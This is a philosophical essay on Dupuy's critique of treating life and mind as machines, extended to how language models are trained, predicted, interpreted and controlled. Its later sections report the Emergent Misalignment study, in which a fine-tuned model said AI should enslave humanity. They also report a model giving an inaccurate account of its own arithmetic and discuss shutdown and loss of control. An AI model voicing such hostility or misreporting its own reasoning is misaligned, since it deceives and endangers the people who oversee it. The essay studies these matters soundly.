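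Several of those who signed worked in the field themselves. Drew Endy had promoted standard biological parts, Craig Venter and John Glass had worked on the minimal cell, and Petra Schwille was trying to build cells from scratch. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards a mirror cell with money from the National Science Foundation, and gave it up. Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Some chemists thought the danger remote, and researchers disagreed about how far work on mirror-image molecules could safely go.

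Surprise played little part in the original project. A mirror bacterium would be a mirror image of something biologists already knew, and its internal chemistry should work the same way. The danger would come from its multiplying unchecked, as Joy feared, even if its makers had specified every molecule. The scientists also proposed Joy's remedy, which was to relinquish a line of research before anyone knew how to complete it.

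The warning also counts against Dupuy's dismissal of moratoriums and his talk of an "inevitable temptation". These researchers were tempted to create mirror bacteria, but organised against doing so once they understood that they might be unable to stop them. However, the forces that Dupuy thought would defeat any limit were unusually weak here. No company was selling mirror bacteria, no army was known to be racing to build them, and researchers could pursue the most promising drugs without them. The scientists were also giving up something that was still years away, and their recommendation was not binding.

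## What happens to nature, knowledge and ethics if life and mind are treated as machines?

The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria feared that the bacteria would kill people. Much of Dupuy's critique does not depend on such dangers. He thought that even if every product of NBIC convergence were safe, the ideas behind the research would change how people see nature, what they count as knowledge, and whether they can hold themselves responsible for what they do.

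Dupuy summed up those ideas, the field's metaphysical research programme, in two maxims. The first is to return the mind to its place in the nature that produced it, which only means that thinking is part of the natural world, as digestion is. The second, which Dupuy mainly objects to, is to do this by treating both nature and the mind as machines, and so as things people could make.

### Bringing the piano to the stool

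In his 2006 essay, Dupuy argued that scientists who say they have brought the mind closer to nature have actually moved nature closer to the mind, by describing it as if a mind had produced it. He compared them to the Swiss clown Grock, who would find his piano stool too far from his grand piano and laboriously drag the piano to the stool. The piano represents nature and the stool represents the mind.

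Dupuy's example of describing life in terms of machines comes from the futurist Broderick. In Broderick's history of life, "genetic algorithms in planetary numbers lurched about on the surface of the earth". They manufactured bodies, the bodies competed, and after billions of years the living world had accumulated a huge amount of compressed information. Dupuy pointed out that people invented genetic algorithms only in the late twentieth century, so Broderick was naming the first cells after human software. Dupuy called the result "artificial nature".

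Broderick's image is odd, because computer scientists devised genetic algorithms by imitating evolution, but someone can use it without believing that a mind made the cell. Astronomers likewise describe the planets with equations that people wrote, without implying that people made the planets. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that natural selection is an algorithm whose steps require no mind. Dupuy's paradox depends on the assumption that an algorithm must be somebody's product, which he doesn't defend. He relied on popular writers because he thought they were too naive to choose their words cautiously, but Broderick's wording is poor evidence of what biologists believe.

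Dupuy expected the debate over how far people may violate nature to become pointless once people saw nature as a machine. In that debate, some environmentalists treated nature as an unchanging model of harmony, and their opponents wanted to free people from it. Scientists on the defensive replied that people are part of nature, so whatever they do is natural. But someone who sees a forest as a machine has no more reason to respect its design than an engineer has to respect the design of last year's engine, so the idea of violating nature loses its meaning.

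Once life is treated as a machine, the next step is to improve its design. Broderick asked whether nanosystems designed by people would bypass evolution's wandering and "leap straight to design success". Dupuy thought it ironic that American science, after its long fight to keep creationism out of the schools, should return to the idea of design, with humanity as the creator. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford (2008), in *Dupuy's "anti-humanism" paper*, saw no irony, because someone can accept that eyes evolved, unlike watches, and still want to redesign them. Blackford is right that these views are consistent. A better objection to Broderick is that designers have not leapt straight to success. The Venter Institute's first designs for a minimal cell failed.

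### Why Dupuy thought Heidegger was wrong about cybernetics

*Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, published by Metanexus, is about how treating life and mind as machines changed people's idea of themselves. Humanism, in this argument, puts the conscious person at the centre, giving things meaning and making them happen. Antihumanists regard that person as an illusion, or at most a by-product of processes nobody directs.

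Heidegger blamed humanism itself for damage that others attributed to a lack of it. He thought Western philosophers had always looked for one being on which everything else depends. For centuries this was God, and then modern philosophers put man in God's place. With technology, people completed the change by treating everything as material for human purposes. Cybernetics, named after the Greek word for "steersman", seemed to him the furthest point of this ambition.

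Dupuy noticed that Heidegger's French followers had used cybernetics to get rid of the conscious subject, which is strange if cybernetics was the triumph of the subject. Cyberneticians had shown that a simple feedback device could imitate a will, much as a thermostat seems to seek a temperature. Freud had explained why people repeat painful experiences by a death wish. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan replaced the wish with the senseless running of an automaton. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss looked for thought that belonged to no individual, in structures of language that operate without the speakers' awareness.

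Dupuy argues that cybernetics both raised and lowered the mind. He says the cyberneticians wanted "the mechanization of the mind, not the humanization of the machine". When people describe the mind as a machine, the mind doing the describing gains the prospect of controlling and even manufacturing minds, while the mind being described sinks to the level of a mechanism. Dupuy compares the two to the ends of a seesaw.

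This is persuasive as a correction to Heidegger, at least for France, where Lacan lectured on psychoanalysis and cybernetics in 1955. It is less clear that cybernetics had to lead to antihumanism. Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950 to warn against using people as if they were parts of a machine. He evidently thought he could explain purpose by feedback and still defend human dignity.

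### Knowing by making

Dupuy's account of what would happen to knowledge starts with the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that the true and the made are interchangeable (*verum factum*). Dupuy dates the formula to 1725, though Vico had published it in 1710. At first it implied that human knowledge of nature was limited, because God made nature and people can only observe it. Later it became a promise that people could be certain about whatever they had made. Mathematics therefore ranked first among the sciences, followed by history and politics, and then physics. Natural scientists claimed a share of this certainty by experimenting and building models, which let them imitate processes they had not made.

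With NBIC convergence, people would know nature by remaking it. Dupuy concluded that they would then know only their own products and no longer nature itself, and that nobody could tell a scientist from an engineer. He saw an early sign of this in disputes over patents on living things, since patent law depends on separating inventions from discoveries.

McCulloch already had this attitude, according to his friend Jerome Lettvin, a neurophysiologist whom Dupuy quotes. McCulloch had grown disappointed with the methods of neuroscience and wanted to know the brain as a builder knows his machine. He would rather risk failing to create a brain than succeed in describing existing brains better.

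But people who remake a natural thing don't necessarily lose sight of the original. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, in the laboratory. He learned something about natural urea by comparing the two and finding that they were the same. Someone who builds an artificial cell can compare it with a natural one in the same way. Dupuy's conclusion follows only if researchers stop making such comparisons or no originals are left.

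The argument also conflicts with the first half of Dupuy's critique. According to Vico's principle, makers know what they make, but Dupuy says that the new engineers will make things they don't understand. The Venter Institute's minimal cell was an example. Dupuy could answer that engineers believe in Vico's principle and then discover that it doesn't hold. But then he cannot also say that they aimed at non-mastery from the start.

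### When a false idea works

Vico's principle is most dangerous when an idea is false but useful. Atlan, the biophysicist who told Dupuy the story of the golem, also gave him the view that cognitive science and molecular biology rest on false metaphors of machines and information. These metaphors still give people power over living things that they never had before.

The usual example of treating life as a machine is describing the genome as a computer program. Dupuy and Grinbaum mention two discoveries that fit this metaphor badly. An egg's cytoplasm, the material around its nucleus, can reset the genome of an adult cell, which is how cloning works, so the supposed program depends on the machine running it. Prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, replicate without any DNA. Yet by treating DNA as a set of instructions, engineers got bacteria to produce human insulin.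 Dupuy feared that such successes would stop people from questioning the metaphor, until nobody could see that it was an illusion. If people think that making something proves they understand it, a working product will seem to prove the metaphor right.

However, scientists sometimes abandon a false idea even after it has been successful. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on the efficiency of steam engines while thinking of heat as a fluid. Physicists kept his result but abandoned the fluid theory within a few decades. At about the same time as Dupuy was warning that the picture of the genome as a program would become unassailable, he and Grinbaum reported that biologists were already replacing it.

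### Who would be responsible?

As people become able to change more things, they have more decisions to make. Nobody is to blame for an inherited disease that nobody can prevent, but once parents can prevent it, doing nothing is also a choice. Dupuy thought NBIC convergence would extend this kind of responsibility to the whole of nature, and that people would need a much more demanding ethics and a stronger will and conscience. But those who see themselves as machines regard will and conscience as mere appearances. He asks in whose name such people will use their power, and says in the Metanexus essay that "the ethical resources at our disposal are diminishing" as fast as responsibilities grow.

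Blackford thought this confused two senses of "object". In the first sense, an object is anything that people can act on and change. Someone who exercises, reads a book about overcoming shyness or drinks coffee to wake up treats himself as an object in this sense. In the second sense, an object is something without feelings, reason or any claim to moral consideration. Dupuy had written that "no raising up can occur without a concomitant lowering". Blackford replied that people change themselves and one another all the time without lowering anyone to an object in the second sense. He also thought ethical resources were growing, since people could now ask whether inherited rules still served what they valued.

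The same goes for explaining the mind. A calculator still adds after an engineer explains how its circuits do it. Similarly, a woman can still have weighed her reasons even if we can describe the neurons that let her do so. Dupuy could answer that the circuits obey physics even when the sum comes out wrong, so nobody can learn from physics alone which answer is correct, and a complete description of a brain would likewise leave open whether its owner decided well. Philosophers still disagree about where standards of right and wrong come from. But people who believe in an immaterial soul have to answer that question too, so it doesn't arise from treating the mind as a machine.

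Dupuy also makes the testable claim that viewing life and mind as machines "prevents us" from meeting our responsibilities. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more on a test after reading a passage by Francis Crick that called free will an illusion. Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce the result. Reading one passage is very different from growing up in a culture that takes the idea for granted, so these experiments don't refute Dupuy, but he needs other evidence for his claim.

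A commenter on Blackford's post, evidently the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, found a better argument in Dupuy's essay, though he admitted he might be reading between the lines. He broadly favoured enhancement but objected that diet and exercise are nothing like the power to rewrite a person's "entire mental landscape and ethical framework". He compared the prospect to a minefield with a few safe paths and no map.

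People can choose new values only by the values they have now, and afterwards they may judge the choice differently. This problem does not depend on the mind being a machine, since a soul that could rewrite its values at will would also face it. In his 2006 essay Dupuy criticised *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report by an American presidential commission, for overlooking this problem. The commission had warned that if people kept changing themselves by genetic engineering, they might lose the idea of a person with a fairly stable character, and so be unsure how to judge the ethics of doing so. Dupuy objected that the future values did not exist yet and that the choice of technology would help to create them, so people could not be uncertain about them as if they were already fixed.

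### The living and the made

Dupuy worried most that people might stop distinguishing living things from lifeless ones, and both from artefacts. He thought human beings had always relied on these distinctions to find their way around the world. In June 2007 researchers meeting at Ilulissat, in Greenland, called for a worldwide effort to build biological components that do not exist in nature. According to the Metanexus essay, supporters such as Ball thought synthetic biology had shown that there is no threshold between living and non-living matter. Scientists who deny that there is anything special to create disturbed Dupuy more than those who claim to equal God.

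Dupuy linked nanotechnology to the blurring of the distinction between living and non-living things because it works at a scale where the distinction doesn't apply. He says it is meaningless to call a DNA molecule alive. That is true, but it doesn't blur the distinction, because an organism can be alive even if none of its molecules is. A gradual boundary wouldn't erase the distinction either. Noon and midnight are different even though nobody can name the minute when day becomes night. Most biologists gave up the idea of a special life force long ago, but the distinction still matters in medicine.

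Dupuy also predicted that a science which denied the difference would be capable of violence as horrifying as suicide attacks, in which the killer no longer values even his own life. He doesn't explain how a view about molecules would lead biologists to contempt for living people, and his support for the comparison is far too weak to justify it.

### Limits without taboos

Supporters of NBIC convergence often assumed that their critics were defending a religious taboo against "playing God". The ETC Group encouraged them in 2007, when it greeted an experiment at the Venter Institute with the words "For the first time, God has competition." (The researchers had moved a genome from one species of bacterium into another, which ETC misread as a greater feat.)

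Dupuy also used the language of divinity. Goffi quotes him as saying that the dream behind nanobiotechnology is to become God ("devenir Dieu"). But Dupuy was describing an ambition, and he did not think religion forbade it. He said that the idea of gods who punish human pride is Greek, whereas the Bible makes man a co-creator of the world. Following several historians and sociologists, he also held that Christianity had helped to rid the world of sacred prohibitions. Science continued this process, and Kant gave it a philosophical basis by describing nature as a realm of causes that contains no purposes and therefore no rules for how people should act.

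If nothing is sacred, people must limit themselves, which left Dupuy with a harder problem than his opponents imagined. In his Innsbruck lecture, he recalled that Rousseau wanted citizens to treat the laws they had made as if they were as external as the laws of nature. But in a society that dreams of making nature to order, nothing is external any more, and everything that happens sooner or later reflects what somebody did or failed to do. Dupuy asked what limits could be based on when people have no authority beyond their own agreement. He called this the most important challenge of the time and said he had no ready-made solution.

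People can obey limits that they know they invented. Drivers know that the council could have chosen a different speed limit, but the limit works because they can see the reason for it and the police enforce it. Dupuy doesn't explain why rules about making life would need a deeper foundation than that. He has a point when people disagree about the reasons for a rule. They mostly agree that road deaths are bad, but they disagree about whether it would be bad to choose a child's character.

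Dupuy comes closest to an answer in the golem story. In Atlan's telling, Jeremiah creates his man at the end of a long ascent in holiness and knowledge, not as a rebellion against God. The creation tests whether he has understood the laws by which God made the world, an idea that anticipates Vico's principle by several centuries. The golem warns Jeremiah but does not accuse him of taking God's place, and Jeremiah then sets his own limit.

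The story leaves out the golem's own interests. The golem can speak and sees a moral problem that its maker missed, yet Jeremiah destroys it. By Blackford's test, which is based on feeling, reason and the ability to reflect, the golem might deserve as much consideration as anyone God had made. If so, destroying it would be killing, and people's inability to tell God's creatures from Jeremiah's would matter less than Dupuy supposes.

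### Frankl's offer

Dupuy ended both the Innsbruck lecture and the Metanexus essay with a story he had heard from his friend Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist who had been secretary to the conferences where cybernetics took shape. A husband and wife survived two different concentration camps and were reunited in Vienna in 1945. About six months later, the wife died of an illness she had caught in the camp. The husband fell into despair, and none of his friends could help him. He finally went to the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who had lost his own wife and parents in the Holocaust.

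After many conversations, Frankl asked the man to suppose that God had given Frankl the power to create a woman exactly like the man's wife. She would remember every joke and every conversation, and he would not be able to tell the two apart. Frankl asked whether he wanted her. The man was silent for a while, said "No thank you, doctor!", and began a new life. Von Foerster concluded from this that people see themselves through the eyes of others.

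Dupuy also used a Greek myth to argue that nobody loves a list of characteristics. Zeus takes the form of Amphitryon to spend a night with Amphitryon's wife, Alcmena. Every description of her husband also fits the god, so every reason she could give for loving one is a reason for loving the other, but she loves only Amphitryon. Dupuy concluded that even a perfect simulation misses something. He feared that people who want to remake the world know its inhabitants only as lists of characteristics, and that if they succeeded, love would become incomprehensible.

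The husband's refusal makes sense, but it doesn't show that his wife had a quality no copy could reproduce. A widow who loses her wedding ring may not want an identical one from the same jeweller, because the new ring wasn't at the wedding. Similarly, Frankl's replica would remember a marriage she had never lived through. Someone who thinks people are machines can recognise this difference in history as well as anyone, since machines have histories too.

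The story is a stronger objection to the hope of immortality in a computer, which Dupuy attributed to Bainbridge. If the replica is not the man's wife, it is hard to see why a computer copy of Bainbridge would be Bainbridge.

### Prometheus or Pelagius?

Larrère took Dupuy's worry about enhancement seriously but thought he had misidentified the ambition behind it. Larrère thought the supporters of enhancement were closer to Pelagius than to Prometheus, the figure critics usually invoke. Prometheus stole fire for the benefit of others and suffered for it, so his story is about power in the service of humanity. Pelagius, a monk whom Augustine opposed in the fifth century, denied that original sin had ruined human nature and taught that each person could achieve perfection by an effort of will. Supporters of enhancement seek happiness instead of salvation, using technology to assist the will.

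Supporters' descriptions of themselves fit her reading fairly well. In a reply to another critic in the same journal, Metanexus' *H+: Transhumanism*, a transhumanist lists the movement's aims as longer lives, greater material abundance and enhanced abilities. These are mostly things a person might want for himself.

If Larrère is right, appeals to human dignity will not be very effective, because the pursuit of one's own happiness is among the most respectable principles of modern ethics. She describes how Bostrom and other transhumanists use this principle when they ask their critics who is entitled to tell another person not to be healthy, happy or long-lived. She therefore moves the argument from humanity's relation to God or nature to people's relations with one another. She gives the example of sport, where a drug that every athlete can take gives none of them a lasting advantage, so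 all must look for the next drug. She asks whether anyone would want to live among people who calculate only their own advantage and see others as rivals, and answers that she would not.

Her example applies to advantages that depend on being ahead of other people, such as a better memory in a competitive examination, but not to health, because ten more years without illness are worth as much to a man whose neighbours have them too. Protection from an infectious disease even helps the neighbours. Her reply also covers only part of what Dupuy was criticising, since a biologist who wants to build a cell from lifeless molecules need not be trying to improve himself. Where it does apply, it lets governments ask whether a particular enhancement would start a competition that leaves nobody better off, without first deciding whether the mind is a machine.

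## Does the argument apply to machine learning?

Dupuy's objections to treating the mind as a machine grew out of his book on the history of cybernetics. According to Stanford University's profile, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, the book explains how the cyberneticians laid the foundations of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. His remarks on AI are brief. In 2004 he included "distributed artificial intelligence" among the fields that already worked by exploring complex structures. The term then meant dividing a problem among many programs that exchanged messages, often with none of them in charge. In 2006 he wrote that engineers could take a complex structure from nature, such as the human brain, or reproduce one artificially as a network of formal neurons, and then find out what it could do.

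Dupuy made the second remark six years before networks of artificial neurons became the dominant method for image recognition and sixteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It sounds like a forecast because today's leading AI systems are such networks, but applying his claim about non-mastery to them is an inference from what he wrote about older systems.

The networks have also changed since McCulloch and Pitts. Their neurons either fired or didn't, and somebody had to wire them up for each task. A modern artificial neuron multiplies each incoming signal by an adjustable number, called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal of varying strength. A large network has billions of weights, which a computer, rather than an engineer, adjusts little by little until the network performs well. This process is the "learning" in machine learning.

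### Who has extended the argument?

Grinbaum, who wrote *Living with Uncertainty* with Dupuy, has since worked on AI. He chairs the digital ethics committee of the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, and has published books on robots and evil (2019) and on machines that talk (2023).

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed extending a category from biology, "dual use research of concern", to powerful language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The category covers research that may be valuable but could also directly threaten public health, the environment or national security. The standard example is the work that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Grinbaum and Adomaitis considered the objection that germs exist in nature and AI systems don't, and answered that the altered flu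 virus hadn't existed in nature either. American biosecurity advisers had listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote the list for AI. For instance, experiments that help a germ resist treatment or escape detection became research on models that make digital systems behave unpredictably or undetectably.

The article keeps Dupuy's picture of creations that escape their makers' control, but doesn't present this as intended. It describes some risks of language models as "unintended by the initial designers and arising from training", whereas Dupuy and Grinbaum wrote in 2005 that people would lose command of their creations "by design". Grinbaum may not have changed his mind, since Adomaitis conceived the section that contains the new wording and Grinbaum only edited it. Still, he seems to have been content to call the loss of control a side effect.

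The philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi arrived at a similar picture, apparently without drawing on Dupuy, who is not in their references. Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, wrote that even the people who build language models cannot fully explain why the models perform so well. Researchers discovered the models' abilities by experiment and look for better models the same way. This fits Dupuy's milder statement that the engineer of the future would be at least as much an explorer as a builder. But Andler and Khamassi blame hubris and the race for first place for leading people to act too fast and skip the usual checks. They suggest that the real threat may be a few self-important "apprentis sorciers" (sorcerer's apprentices) at the head of the industry. Dupuy thought the new engineers would replace this traditional kind of reckless person.

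### How engineers train a language model

CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), an opinion from France's pilot committee on digital ethics, describes how developers combine several kinds of learning. In outline, the work goes like this:

1. **Setting up.** Engineers choose the size and layout of the network and collect an enormous amount of text. Software cuts the text into "tokens", which are words or pieces of words. The weights start as random numbers.
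2. **Pretraining.** The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The computer checks which token actually came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.
3. **Fine-tuning.** Engineers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.
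4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces many answers, people or programs score them, and the computer shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. **Testing.** Engineers set the model tasks, and testers try to provoke it into bad behaviour.

In pretraining, the computer measures the network's errors with a number called the loss. Suppose the text reads "She put the kettle on the" and the next word is "stove". If the network gave "stove" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that word is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If a change in the weights raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to about 1.6. The aim of pretraining is to make the average loss as small as possible.

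Dupuy's engineer takes a complex structure and explores what it can do. This fits the first step in building a language model poorly, because a network with random weights produces only gibberish and nobody bothers to explore it. It doesn't fit pretraining either, where engineers begin with a function, predicting text, and have a computer search for a structure that performs it. Starting from a function is what Dupuy called top-down design, but a top-down designer also devises the structure, which nobody does in pretraining. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also start from the behaviour engineers want, although the engineers find many of the settings by a long process of trial and error, as CNPEN points out.

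Testing does match Dupuy's description. By then the engineers have a very complex structure, and they have to probe it to learn what it can do because they didn't train it directly for everything they wanted. They trained it to predict the next word of existing text, such as old web pages. That has little use in itself, but a network that predicts well tends to pick up other abilities, which is why engineers train for it. For example, a network that has to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" does better if it can multiply.

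Training also gets around von Neumann's difficulty with describing how people recognise triangles. An engineer can now train a network to recognise them by supplying thousands of labelled pictures. Even then, the engineer has no short description of how to recognise a triangle, so von Neumann may well have been right to suspect that none exists. When Dupuy used this difficulty to argue for bottom-up design, he didn't consider that engineers might specify a function by examples and leave a computer to find the structure.

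### "Grown more than they are built"

AI developers describe their systems in terms Dupuy would have recognised. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credited to his co-founder Chris Olah. He compared the process to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but cannot foresee the exact structure that results. OpenAI made the same point in 2024 by contrasting neural networks with cars. Engineers design a car from parts with known specifications, but with a neural network they design only the procedure that trains it.

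This confirms that developers don't specify the inner workings of what they make, but it doesn't show that they like it that way. Most people who grow things want a predictable crop. Amodei thought outsiders were right to be alarmed that AI companies did not understand their own products, and he wrote the essay to urge more research on understanding them. He had an interest in saying so, since Anthropic was known for that research, but an engineer who prized non-mastery would be unlikely to have described it as an emergency.

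Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing deep learning*, called the field an unusual combination of technical mastery and mystery. This combination counts against a different part of Dupuy's critique, his fear that engineers would come to think they knew nature because they could remake it. In *L'IA generative et la science … avec un peu d'éthique*, slides for a talk on AI and science, Grinbaum quoted Feynman's 1988 line "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman's line means that people must be able to create a thing to understand it, whereas Vico's principle is that they understand whatever they create. Language models are a clear counterexample to Vico's principle, as their makers admit. At least in this field, then, success has not persuaded engineers that making a thing proves they understand it.

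### What engineers can predict

Engineers can predict a model's average loss fairly well, which gives them considerable control over something that grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by about 11 per cent, as long as the network and the supply of text were also enlarged in proportion. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says the company predicted the model's final loss from much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

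But engineers can use a trend of this kind only to predict what more of the same method will achieve, not to find out whether a better method exists. Kaplan's team had advised putting most of any extra computation into larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network a quarter the size of the company's earlier model Gopher on more than four times as much text. The smaller network used about the same computation and did better.

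The loss is also a poor measure of particular abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and large ones had it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. On some arithmetic tests, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). At 70 per cent per digit it scores 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores 59 per cent. The score seems to leap even though the underlying skill improves steadily.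 When researchers gave credit for each digit, they saw a smooth and more predictable rise.

Not every jump disappears this way. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. That year Charlie Snell and colleagues could forecast some jumps by fine-tuning smaller models on the task, but only for models trained with up to about four times as much computation. By then the dispute was mainly about how far ahead engineers could forecast, and they couldn't forecast particular abilities very far ahead.

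Behaviour has been harder to foresee than ability. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code and said that AI should enslave humanity. The hostility did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security. The researchers could describe this pattern afterwards, but the training examples had not mentioned enslaving anyone.

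Developers hope for unexpected abilities, but they treat unexpected hostility as a fault and try to train it away. They spend large sums on bigger models partly in the hope of abilities that nobody can list beforehand, which is the closest mainstream AI comes to Dupuy's engineer who wants to be surprised. Even so, they mostly recognise a new ability by a high score on an existing test.

### Rewarding novelty

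One branch of machine learning does reward novelty itself. Andler and Khamassi explain why with the example of robots in a large maze. The programmer knows that the exit is to the north but doesn't know the way. If robots score points for getting closer to the exit, the programmer will discard any robot that heads south. But if the only route runs a long way south before it turns back, this scoring eliminates the robots that were following it. The programmer can fix this by adding a bonus for taking a path no earlier robot has taken.

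The American computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and rewarded only novelty. In 2011, they reported that their method found the exit of a hard simulated maze in 39 of 40 attempts, while a method that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argued that people achieve the most ambitious things by following whatever is new and interesting instead of an objective. Stanley later led a team at OpenAI. Both men closely fit Dupuy's description of engineers who measure success by surprise.

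Lehman and Stanley still recommended the method because it got robots out of mazes. The robots also stayed inside a simulation whose walls the programmers had drawn. Andler and Khamassi think a robot needs some freedom of this kind to learn anything difficult, and they accept that more freedom makes unwanted behaviour more likely. On their account, engineers give up control over how a robot reaches a goal because they want it to get there.

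### Is the surprise real?

Dupuy's argument depends on life's capacity to create something radically new. Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician at the École normale supérieure in Paris, would deny that language models have this capacity. In *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, he argued that what emerges from a language model is unpredictable only in the way a hurricane is. A cloud may look like an elephant, and a string of words may look like an idea, but people supply the meaning in both cases. In his view, living things and human beings produce novelty out of a history, a body and a willingness to take risks. His example is a jazz singer who dares to change a few notes of a standard in front of an audience.

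Longo also said that language models could not produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive an absurdity from it. He thought such proofs needed longer chains of connections than the models' methods could handle. His claim is hard to reconcile with language models' results on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems often call for such proofs. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote correct proofs for five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

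His picture of a model as a search through stored correlations is doubtful as well. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had developed an internal record of where the pieces were, and that changing this record changed the moves it predicted. The French philosopher Thibaut Giraud goes further, arguing in a book reviewed by La Vie des idées (2026) that humans have lost their monopoly on language.

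The dispute matters less for Dupuy's argument than it seems to. If Longo is right, language models lack the creativity of life, and the engineers who build them are not reproducing life's essential capacity. But the engineers may still be unable to predict what the models will do, and something can cause harm without being creative, as a hurricane does.

Longo identified one kind of unpredictability that engineers add on purpose. A model that always produced the most probable next token would give the same answer to the same question every time. Developers therefore have the computer draw at random from the most likely tokens, and Longo thinks they do this to create an illusion of creativity. A setting called the temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but they still would not know how the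 model will answer a question that nobody has yet asked it.

### What engineers can explain

A language model's developer can, in principle, read every weight and record every signal, but it is hard to turn those billions of numbers into an explanation that a person can follow. Researchers in "interpretability" look for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to recognisable ideas and trace how one pattern affects another.

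In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of signals estimated the rough size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the sum of 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. So tracing gave the researchers an explanation that the model's own account did not. But their method produced a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

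Amodei hoped in 2025 that interpretability would be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had less encouraging results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding recognisable ideas inside a network. The team reported in March 2025 that the tool had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and it made work on the tool a lower priority.

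Companies go on training models they cannot explain, so a critic in Dupuy's spirit might take such setbacks as evidence that they want the models to stay mysterious. But companies also pay people to build tools for interpreting the models, which they would not do if they wanted that.

### Which kinds of control are missing?

Of the four kinds of control, explanation is the weakest in machine learning, and developers gave some of it up knowingly. As Andler and Khamassi recount, AI researchers for decades mainly wrote programs that applied logical rules to symbols. A programmer could usually trace why such a program reached its answer. That approach stalled, and researchers chose networks that learned from data because they performed much better, even though they were harder to explain. This supports the limited version of Dupuy's claim, that engineers deliberately accept less control as part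 of a method. But researchers didn't need to find obscurity attractive to choose the networks, since better performance was reason enough.

Developers can specify a lot, but often not exactly what they mean. Andler and Khamassi imagine a roboticist who wants an object moved as fast as possible, and whose robot throws it across the room and breaks it. People leave many rules like "don't break it" unsaid because other people already know them. A model that refuses every doubtful request is also easier to predict but less useful, and not everyone wants developers to impose as many rules as they can. CNPEN, a committee of ethicists and other experts that does not sell models, advised designers against "over-policing" and said that limits should be proportionate to proven risks.

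Whether a model can be stopped depends on who has a copy. A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it, and a company that keeps the file on its own computers can shut the model down. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, and the company cannot recall the weights. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare this to biology after the Registry of Standard Biological Parts made its tools widely available. They mention Stanford's Alpaca, a capable language model that its makers described in 2023 as cheap and easy to reproduce.

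People who publish a model's weights deliberately give up the power to stop it, which almost none of the engineers in Dupuy's examples did. Some publishers consider it a benefit that no company can switch the model off. They want users to have control instead of the company, and each user can still turn off his own copy. But if one of those copies turned out to be dangerous, nobody could stop them all.

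## Are AI developers trying to lose control?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to stop it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own computers. Dupuy's claim is about aims, so testing it on these companies means looking at what they want from their models and what they do when they lose control of one.

### Three explanations

Suppose that AI developers are losing some control over their systems. Dupuy's explanation would be that they want to. Joy's would be accident or negligence, since he thought researchers caught up in discovery failed to see what their inventions would do. Competition offers another explanation, in which developers see the danger and dislike it but accept it, because a company that slows down by itself falls behind. These explanations predict different behaviour:

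| | Aim | Accident or negligence | Accepted cost of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a failure | Developers look forward to losing control | They don't see the failure coming, or don't look | They warn of it and carry on |
| After a failure | They leave the gap open or look for another | They close it, and such failures become rarer | They close it as far as they can without falling behind |
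| If somebody offers an equally capable system that is easier to control | They turn it down | They take it | They take it |
| If their rivals agree to slow down | They carry on | They slow down only if they have noticed the danger | They slow down too |

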